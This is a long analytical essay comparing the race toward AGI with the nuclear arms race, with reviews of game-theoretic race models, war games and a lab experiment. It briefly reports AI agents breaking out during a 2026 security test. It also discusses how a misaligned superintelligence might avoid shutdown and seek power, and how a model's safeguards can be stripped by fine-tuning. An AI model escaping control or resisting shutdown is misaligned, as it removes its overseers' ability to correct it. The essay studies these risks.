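Nuclear reactors and bombs rely on the same physics but are different products, whereas an AI company sells much the same model to everyone. A system that finds security holes for a bank can also find them for a thief, which makes arms control harder. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked partly because inspectors could tell forbidden missiles from permitted ones. Hickey's study of that treaty, summarised by Hatz, recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart so that inspection might one day be possible.

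Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how they benefit the countries that have them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes the value of the bomb as binary, because a country either has one or does not, and even an old, crude weapon changes how other countries treat it. The strategic value of AI is continuous, so a country with the second-best model may have most of the benefits of the best one. If that stays true, the AI competition has no finish line, and the word "race" is misleading. People who expect superintelligence reply that some future system will be so powerful that being slightly behind will be as bad as having nothing.

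### Chips, copies and inspectors

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments can restrict both. AI has no such ingredient, according to AI Frontiers. The closest equivalent is computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chips have fewer suppliers than uranium, which many countries mine, and in that respect they are easier to control.

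The comparison weakens once a model has been trained, because the model is a file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders, but nobody can do much to stop a model from spreading after an open release. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little further on dangerous material. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (August 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, had reached frontier-level performance.

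Stealing an AI model also gives a country more than stealing a bomb design did. Soviet spies brought home the design of a bomb, but their country still had to produce the plutonium. A spy who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

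Many writers whose work Hatz reviewed doubt that a copy of the IAEA could verify an AI agreement between rivals, since software changes quickly and is hard to detect, and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. He studied nuclear inspections and concluded that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Chips would be harder to detect than uranium, however, because they give off no radiation.

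The chip approach may also work only for a limited time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors could then miss a superintelligence project even if they counted every large data centre in the world.

After Hiroshima, governments agreed about what nuclear weapons could do, but no comparable event has produced such agreement about AI. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes from nuclear history that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first.

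One Cold War precedent applies unusually well to AGI. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling such systems. But according to Hatz, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety methods may well require the same.

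### A product that might act for itself

A warhead has no aims, whereas AI agents make plans of their own. The closest nuclear weapons came to acting for themselves was the Soviet "dead hand" system, which set a precedent for automating the decision to launch but did not make its own plans. OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity test in 2026, and Axios reported that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models too.

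Rendall and colleagues explain why this might get worse. Training rewards a system for what it does without revealing why it does it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The system may then behave quite differently in a new setting. A superintelligence could do terrible harm without malice, as a by-product of some other goal, for instance by using up resources that people need. Whatever its goal was, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

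It is still unclear how much weight to give this. The researcher Rose Hadshar, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluded in 2023 that nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The break-ins of 2026 show that agents can act against their makers' wishes, but they don't show that agents seek power.

### A race the winner can also lose

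One of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues name, being overtaken by a rival, is familiar from the nuclear race, and AI changes little about it except perhaps the speed. Another, war, is also familiar, but AI would add new ways for it to start. Commanders with less time to think might hand more decisions to machines. Each side might misjudge the balance of power, because nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count aircraft. A state that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan, where so many of the chips used for AI are made, is already a likely place for a war between the United States and China.

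Some people think the AI race is worse than the nuclear one because it adds a new danger, loss of control. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls it a "suicide race" because everyone loses if anyone's system escapes control. In *Time* in 2023, Katja Grace compared the race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but each person worries that somebody else will run, and thinks he would run more carefully than the others.

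Nuclear powers could also lose from their own arms race. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that the bomb brought the United States unmatched influence but also began an arms race that brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. Yet the first American bombs posed little threat to Americans, apart from accidents, until another country had bombs too, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would endanger its makers from the start.

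This changes the calculation of whether to sprint. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sprinting raises a competitor's chance of finishing first from 40% to 60% and the chance of a disaster for everyone from 5% to 15%. Count the competitor's own safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0. If a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster, it also counts as 0. Sprinting is then worth 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51 and holding back is worth 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the competitor sprints.

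Now suppose that a rival's safe win is worth 0.8, because the new medicines and cheaper goods would reach everybody. Sprinting is worth 0.85 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.78. Holding back is worth 0.95 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.84, so it is the better choice. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, but here the competitor minds losing less. Tegmark's phrase therefore describes some races to AGI better than others, and a government that regards second place as ruin might rationally accept a large risk of disaster.

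### Whether second place would mean ruin

For a nuclear power, that depends largely on whether its weapons would still protect it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can hit back. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview how a rival might remove that ability. It could disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. It might also use AI to find and destroy all the other side's weapons at once. According to the interview's title, AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence (80000_Hours, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*).

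James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect the deterrent. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, but biological warfare still turned out to be a real risk.

Submarines are the hardest case for pessimists who think AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, because they are so difficult to find. A paper from OpenAI gives a reason not to rely on them indefinitely, by considering what would happen if AI compressed a century of military science into each decade. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, military science would be fifty years past the point otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life. The paper does not predict that this will happen. Faster science would help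 people hide submarines as well as hunt them, so deterrence would become less predictable in this scenario but would not necessarily fail.

Fearon may well be right, and if he is, a country that comes second does not face ruin, because it can still retaliate. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike can make governments quick to attack during a crisis. Governments would therefore also have to believe that they could retaliate.

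Some sceptics go further and expect AI to spread the way ordinary technologies do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects would arrive over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Ding and Allan Dafoe reached a compatible conclusion about armies from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the important weapons, such as drones, which still have to be manufactured, so a more capable model does not quickly lead to military dominance.

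If these writers are right, the nuclear comparison exaggerates how sudden the danger would be. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, instead compares the danger to nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climate and food failures that might follow a nuclear war. The comparison refers to disinformation, polarisation and other damage that builds up across society. The argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and armies but weaker for AI research, because a company that builds a better research assistant can use it in its own offices the same day, without going through procurement.

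### The case for getting ahead

Aschenbrenner's argument for racing starts from the same fear of loss of control that leads other people to oppose a race. He wrote that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China could still catch up, and that an authoritarian government that won might use the technology to make its rule permanent. In his view, if the United States were only a few weeks ahead at the critical moment, it would not dare to stop for safety, whereas "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use some of that lead for extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

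Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two arguments for his side. If AI can cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it would mean more deaths and lower welfare. Alignment research may also need advanced systems, both to study and to do some of the research, in which case slowing all AI development would slow safety work too.

They then argue against racing, mostly without rejecting these premises. Much safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, but if a race keeps a developer from stopping, bad results are useless to it. They also point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI lasts half as long, so researchers have half as much time to learn from it. Even if alignment were solved, the loser of a race might start a preventive war, or a small group might seize power with a perfectly obedient system. Laws and treaties also take time,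 however capable the software becomes.

They also doubt that the winner would gain the advantage Aschenbrenner expects. If AI ability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it might not dominate one at level 29. Spies could steal the leader's model, and competitors could train cheaper imitations on its answers. A rival that saw the gap widening might resort to sabotage.

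Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the stages of their argument with payoffs for two rivals. Each row below gives one rival's payoffs at one stage. They warn that only the ranking of the numbers within a row matters, not their exact size.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
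| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which each side does better by cooperating if it trusts the other to cooperate, and by racing if it doesn't. If the numbers in the bottom row were exact, a country would do better to race once it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to do so.

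In the third row, racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the strict sense, as the two philosophers say, but it still never does worse than holding back, a point they pass over quickly. If the rival holds back, both choices score 3, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 instead of 0. So in their table, the dangers of a race and the doubts about domination are not enough to give restraint an advantage. That advantage comes from the prospect of cooperation, for which they raised the figure from 3 to 5 based on an argument, not a measurement.

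They mention that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen their case, but they leave this out of the table. If a race by both sides were likely enough to end in extinction, its payoff would fall below 0, and in the bottom row holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. This is essentially Tegmark's view. The conclusion then depends on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

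Part of this criticism does not apply to Aschenbrenner's plan. The calculation about halved time treats every generation of AI alike, while his plan saves time for the most important one. A year of caution near the end could be worth more than several years of studying weak systems. However, the plan fails if the lead is too short to allow that caution, and a downloadable Chinese model with frontier-level performance suggests that leads are short. It also fails, as Rendall and colleagues objected, if the leader does not want to stop.

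Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They call that case unrealistic because each side's behaviour affects the other's, and a country that races out of fear of a rival may cause that rival to race.

### Stopping a rival by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way out in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return, and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would wreck the project. It might begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither would try to become the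 sole possessor of superintelligence.

The proposal has some merit even for people who dislike threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could slow the most advanced projects for a while and leave more time for safety research and diplomacy. It also doesn't require the parties to trust each other.

Their main objection is that the threat could become much more dangerous as defences improved. A well-protected project might use AI to repair its own software and become almost immune to hacking, which would leave only the threat of missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country. A government might also fire on a building in the mistaken belief that it housed a secret training run. Deterrence also requires the other side to know about the threat and believe it.

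Mutual assured destruction had an advantage over MAIM because it threatened a response to an unmistakable act, a nuclear attack. MAIM requires a government to strike before any harm has happened, based on evidence about a computer project that may look much as it did a year earlier. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over activity that appears harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. A threat that is hard to believe may fail to deter, and the government that made it might then feel obliged to carry it out.

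Better algorithms weaken the deterrence scheme further, because they reduce the need for large data centres that an enemy could find and hit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that rivals would train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre a hostile superpower, which would give those systems good reasons to seek power. They leave open whether states should attempt deterrence at all, and regard it as a temporary measure at best.

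### How much of the comparison survives

The comparison is most reliable about how people in the race behave. Fear of a rival, poor information about that rival, and a growing number of groups with a stake in continuing are not specific to nuclear technology, so all three could appear in a race to AGI. Commercial investment may make the pressure from these groups stronger than it was in the Cold War.

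The comparison with nuclear weapons is a much less reliable guide to control. Restricting chips could do some of what restricting uranium did, but only while the best models need huge data centres, and it would do nothing about models already in circulation. A stand-off based on threats of sabotage is unlikely to be as stable as the nuclear one, which was itself less stable than it looked.

Nuclear history shows that states will accept a serious risk of catastrophe to avoid falling behind. It can't show how likely an AI system is to escape its makers' control, because nuclear weapons could never do that. If the chance is very low, the AI race is less dangerous than the nuclear one, with a real but secondary risk of war. If the chance is even a few per cent and the loss of control would be permanent, the AI race is at least as dangerous, and the leading country has as much reason to slow down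 as the one behind it.

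## Why competitors cut safety: formal models and role-play exercises

A competitor with good reason to slow down may hurry anyway. Game theorists explain this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Several researchers have used the idea to explain the safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between spending time and resources on safety or on getting ahead.

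### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses its level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

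A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Without information about capability, all the teams face the same decision, so the equilibrium is a level of safety that each would keep if all the others chose it too. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning.

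Suppose one team now trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and a success of its own is worth e more than a rival's. The benefit is therefore εse/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, it now wins with a more dangerous AI. This costs ε times its chance of winning, or ε/n.

At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives

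s = µ/(en)

The teams choose full safety when µ is at least en. When µ is lower, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which becomes 1 − 1/(en) if µ = 1.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster when e = 1 | Risk of disaster when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Two bitter rivals reach an equilibrium that leaves both worse off than full safety would. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, so each has an even chance of winning and an even chance that its AI works if it wins, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would expect 0.5, but either could then cut its safety to 0.9, win about 60% of the time and raise its expected payoff to about 0.54. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone only when both are at 0.5, where a move to either 0.4 or 0.6 would lower that team's expected payoff to 0.24.

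Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they weaken each team's reason to be careful. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so its AI is less likely to be the one that fails.

Enmity makes winning worth a risk, and without it no team would cut safety. µ sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in capability far outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting safety. Its inverse, 1/µ, is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Halving decisiveness lowers the risk exactly as much as halving enmity.

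The model's other assumptions matter as much. It subtracts safety from capability, which assumes that precautions slow a team down. A company whose safety work also made its product more reliable, and so easier to sell, would face a weaker tradeoff. The model also assumes that full safety removes all risk, but nobody knows how to do that with a very powerful AI, so the zero in the table is better read as no added risk from racing. Finally, the teams move only once, and the model leaves out regulators, customers and any chance to strike a deal.

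Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the risk by building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. They also found that teams took more risks when they knew more about capabilities.

### When regulation helps

Unlike the 2013 model, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) allows for the possibility that more safety isn't always better for the teams as a group. Developers compete in pairs over a series of steps. Each step earns them a small benefit, and the developer that finishes first takes a much larger prize. Following safety procedures reduces a developer's earnings at every step. A developer that skips them avoids that loss and moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. An inspector may also catch it, in which case it earns nothing for that step.

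Some developers always follow the safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more, so profitable behaviour spreads without anyone calculating an equilibrium.

Suppose the big prize in a race is close and skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast. If every competitor skips it, each earns 1.5 times as much in a given time but keeps those earnings only if it avoids a setback. Skipping safety is then better for the group as long as the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%.

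Individual developers keep skipping safety well beyond that point. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival, while two developers of the same type get half each on average. Against an even mix of rivals, a careless developer wins three times as much as a careful one, before counting speed and setbacks. Carelessness spreads unless the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%.

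In the model, regulation helps when the risk from skipping safety is between 33% and 78%. In that range everyone skips safety, although they would all do better by following the procedures. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation, and below 33%, enforcing safety would make them worse off. When the final prize is far off, the steady income from each step matters more and careful developers usually prevail. In some of those cases, the group would gain if its members took more risks.

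The argument against regulating low-risk races depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the competitors' own earnings, and they found the same pattern when a setback hits all competitors at once. They don't count a disaster that kills people outside the race. Adding those people's losses would lower the 33% threshold without making any developer more careful, so regulation would help at a wider range of risk levels.

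### The suicide region

One might expect a large enough disaster to frighten everybody into waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. He considers the end of a race, when either of two rivals could deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost, I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the winner takes its whole value, V. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are

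- for deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because competitors in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

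For example, suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 500. A competitor will deploy once the AGI is worth more than 12.5, even though deployment has a negative expected payoff below 137.5. If the AGI is worth 100, deploying first has an expected payoff of −30, which is better than the −100 from letting the rival deploy first. Making the disaster ten times worse raises the 137.5 threshold to about 1,260 but leaves the 12.5 threshold unchanged.

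Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's AGI race, in which waiting doesn't protect one side from the other's accident. A country that doesn't launch a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't strike either, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes.

The result gets worse when competitors think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose one competitor believes its own AGI has a 0.8 probability of being safe and its rival's has 0.7. Going first then seems to reduce the expected damage by 0.1 × 500, or 50, which is more than the cost of deploying. The competitor would therefore deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. If both sides think this way, the people who worry most about disaster will also hurry the most.

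Tan suggests two remedies. A regulator could make a developer deposit money that it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the damage the disaster would do to each side, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. The rivals could also agree to share the winnings. In the example above, the side that came second would need to be sure of about 48% of the value before the first side lost its reason to deploy too early.

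Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarmed everyone, would do little to slow the race, because it would raise D, which has already dropped out. This is less convincing, because an accident might also persuade people that AGI is less likely to be safe than they thought, and π still affects the threshold for deploying. If they revised π from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold would double from 12.5 to 25. They would become more cautious, though still far less cautious than the danger warrants.

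### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk.

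A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and in a stag hunt if it is less. In a stag hunt, both could settle on normal development, or both could race out of mistrust.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is worth 16, so the countries race if c is 10 but can cooperate if c is 30. Once one country accelerates, though, both incur c, so the other might as well accelerate too. As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, this relies on the simplifying assumption that two countries racing is no more dangerous than one. If it were more dangerous, a country might do better to hold back even after its rival had started.

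In another version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development pays well in the meantime, because a country that breaks the agreement then loses many rounds of income. As AGI gets closer, a country has less income to lose by breaking an agreement, so the countries can keep one more easily if they make it early.

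A bad enough disaster makes restraint possible in both RAND's model and the 2013 model. In the 2013 model, enmity measures how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster, so it falls as the disaster gets worse. Suppose each team rates its own success at 100, a rival's at 20 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 0.8, and with two teams and µ = 1 the risk of disaster is 37.5%. If each team rates the disaster at −300 instead, enmity falls to 0.2 and both choose full safety.

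The models differ on what a competitor expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, with the same chance of disaster, while RAND allows for both to hold back. Tan says this is because RAND describes the time before a race starts, whereas his model describes one already under way. But rivals can stop in the middle of a race if each believes the other will. In the invented example, deploying first was worth −30, and both sides would get 0 if neither deployed. Two rivals who trusted each other would wait, so the suicide region could equally well be the bad outcome of a stag hunt.

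The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches this conclusion with a simple calculation. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone gets the winner's payoff if the AI is aligned and doom's payoff if it isn't. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected value when the chance of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because that matters only if the other side builds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the superintelligence race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and conclude that cooperation is achievable.

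A commenter on the post reasonably objected that a leader who expected superintelligence to save them from dying of old age might value winning soon enormously, which would push the threshold back up. Restraint may also not be the only alternative to a sprint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage each other if they play only one round.

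All of this shows that competitors who understand the danger, and would suffer from it themselves, could still cut safety. This answers the objection that no sane company would risk destroying itself. But a model can only establish that such a mechanism is possible. It can't show how strong the mechanism is in reality, because nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for the companies building AGI, and small changes in either can greatly change the result. Two teams with µ = 1 face a 50% risk if enmity is 1 and none if it is 0.5, so the 50% should not be read as a forecast. The models also leave out lawsuits, lost customers and resignations, any of which could give a company a reason to be careful.

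### Role-play exercises

People in role-play exercises at least make their own decisions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe what they saw in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. In at least 39 of the 43 sessions, some players worked on AI development or governance or were training to.

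Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, every team chooses a couple of policy actions and decides what research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides the results. A team that gets far enough can deploy a radically transformative AI, roughly equivalent to AGI, and a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

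The players in charge of companies spent much time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. Near the end of a game, they typically put most of their research into capability, then rushed to add the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a chance to delay, but no team ever did so because of an imminent safety concern.

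In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching AGI. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and usually at least one team broke them. The games that went well tended to involve cooperation between the governments, or a pause before anyone reached AGI. Players paused only while AGI was still some way off, which fits RAND's finding that agreements are easier to keep at that stage.

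The game's rules may explain much of why players who knew about the risks never delayed at the end. Each team has formal conditions for victory, and many teams were ready to deploy on the final turn, when waiting meant not winning at all. Real managers would have more reason to wait, because their company would still exist the next day and they could die in the disaster themselves.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so they can't treat that pattern as a discovery. Most players were American or European, so the finding that "China" behaved more responsibly than the companies mainly reflects how Westerners imagine China.

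*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a different kind of exercise, run by RAND, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a sudden AI-related crisis. RAND designed these exercises to find out how the United States should prepare for AGI, not to measure whether rivals cut safety.

### A laboratory race

In an experiment, researchers can offer participants real money and record every choice. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. About 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland. They played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

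In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 more points, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could have a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

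With a speed gain of 1.5, each of the three ranges in Han and colleagues' earlier model contains one of these levels. That model suggests that people should behave much more safely at 90% than at 60%, although the rules of the two races differ. The researchers had registered the same prediction in advance, but the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, took more risks than the other two. One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the regressions agree on the direction.

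The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rival. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. In the kind of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis, and only barely. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these later findings were exploratory and don't show cause and effect.

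The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when an accident would harm everyone. A more basic problem is that every participant had a rival. Unsafe paid more in each round even without counting the race, so many people might have chosen it without a rival. Having some participants develop the technology alone, with the same payments and risk of a setback, would show how much of the risk-taking comes from competition.

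## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

When the public learns how far an AI company has come, so do its competitors. This is the main theoretical objection to open reporting of AI progress. In their 2013 model of an AI race, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew more about capabilities. The size of the increase depends on whether a team knows only its own capability or its rival's as well.

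### Private and public knowledge

If two teams have enmity (e) of 0.5 and capabilities (c) between 0 and µ = 1, both choose full safety (s = 1) when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own.

Now suppose each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. The equilibrium for two teams becomes

s = c/(1 + e)

up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.2, and a team with 0.9 keeps 0.6. The more capable team always wins. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages two-thirds, so the winner's safety averages 0.44 and the risk of disaster is 56%.

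A team that knows it is weak has little reason to worry about the safety of an AI it is unlikely to finish. When weak teams cut safety, they close in on stronger ones, which then cut safety too. In this example, every team's score, capability minus safety (c − s), is a third of its capability. The scores therefore span a third of the range they would otherwise cover, so a small cut in safety lets a team overtake three times as many possible rivals.

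If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between the two matters. The weaker team could win by cutting its safety far enough, but its AI would then be more dangerous. The leader can keep its safety level as high as the gap divided by e before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the rival. With a gap of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to drop below 0.2, so winning would be worth at most 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the rival (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader were any more careful, the rival would cut safety and pass it.

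The model's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the race is always safest when companies know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own. No disclosure rule could bring that about, because companies test their own systems. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, which show that publicity sometimes makes the race safer and sometimes more dangerous.

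Private knowledge is dangerous when both teams are weak, because then even the winner has cut corners, while public knowledge is dangerous when the teams are close in capability. Doubling the range of capabilities quarters the chance that both teams are weak but only about halves the chance of a close race. With e at 1, raising the range µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33% to 8% when knowledge is private and from 42% to 23% when it is public.

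Extra teams can make a race safer when knowledge is private, because a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Extra teams never reduce the risk in the other two cases.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree to slow down.

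### When luck matters

The 2013 model leaves no room for luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing for a powerful military technology and let the lower score win sometimes. A state's chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

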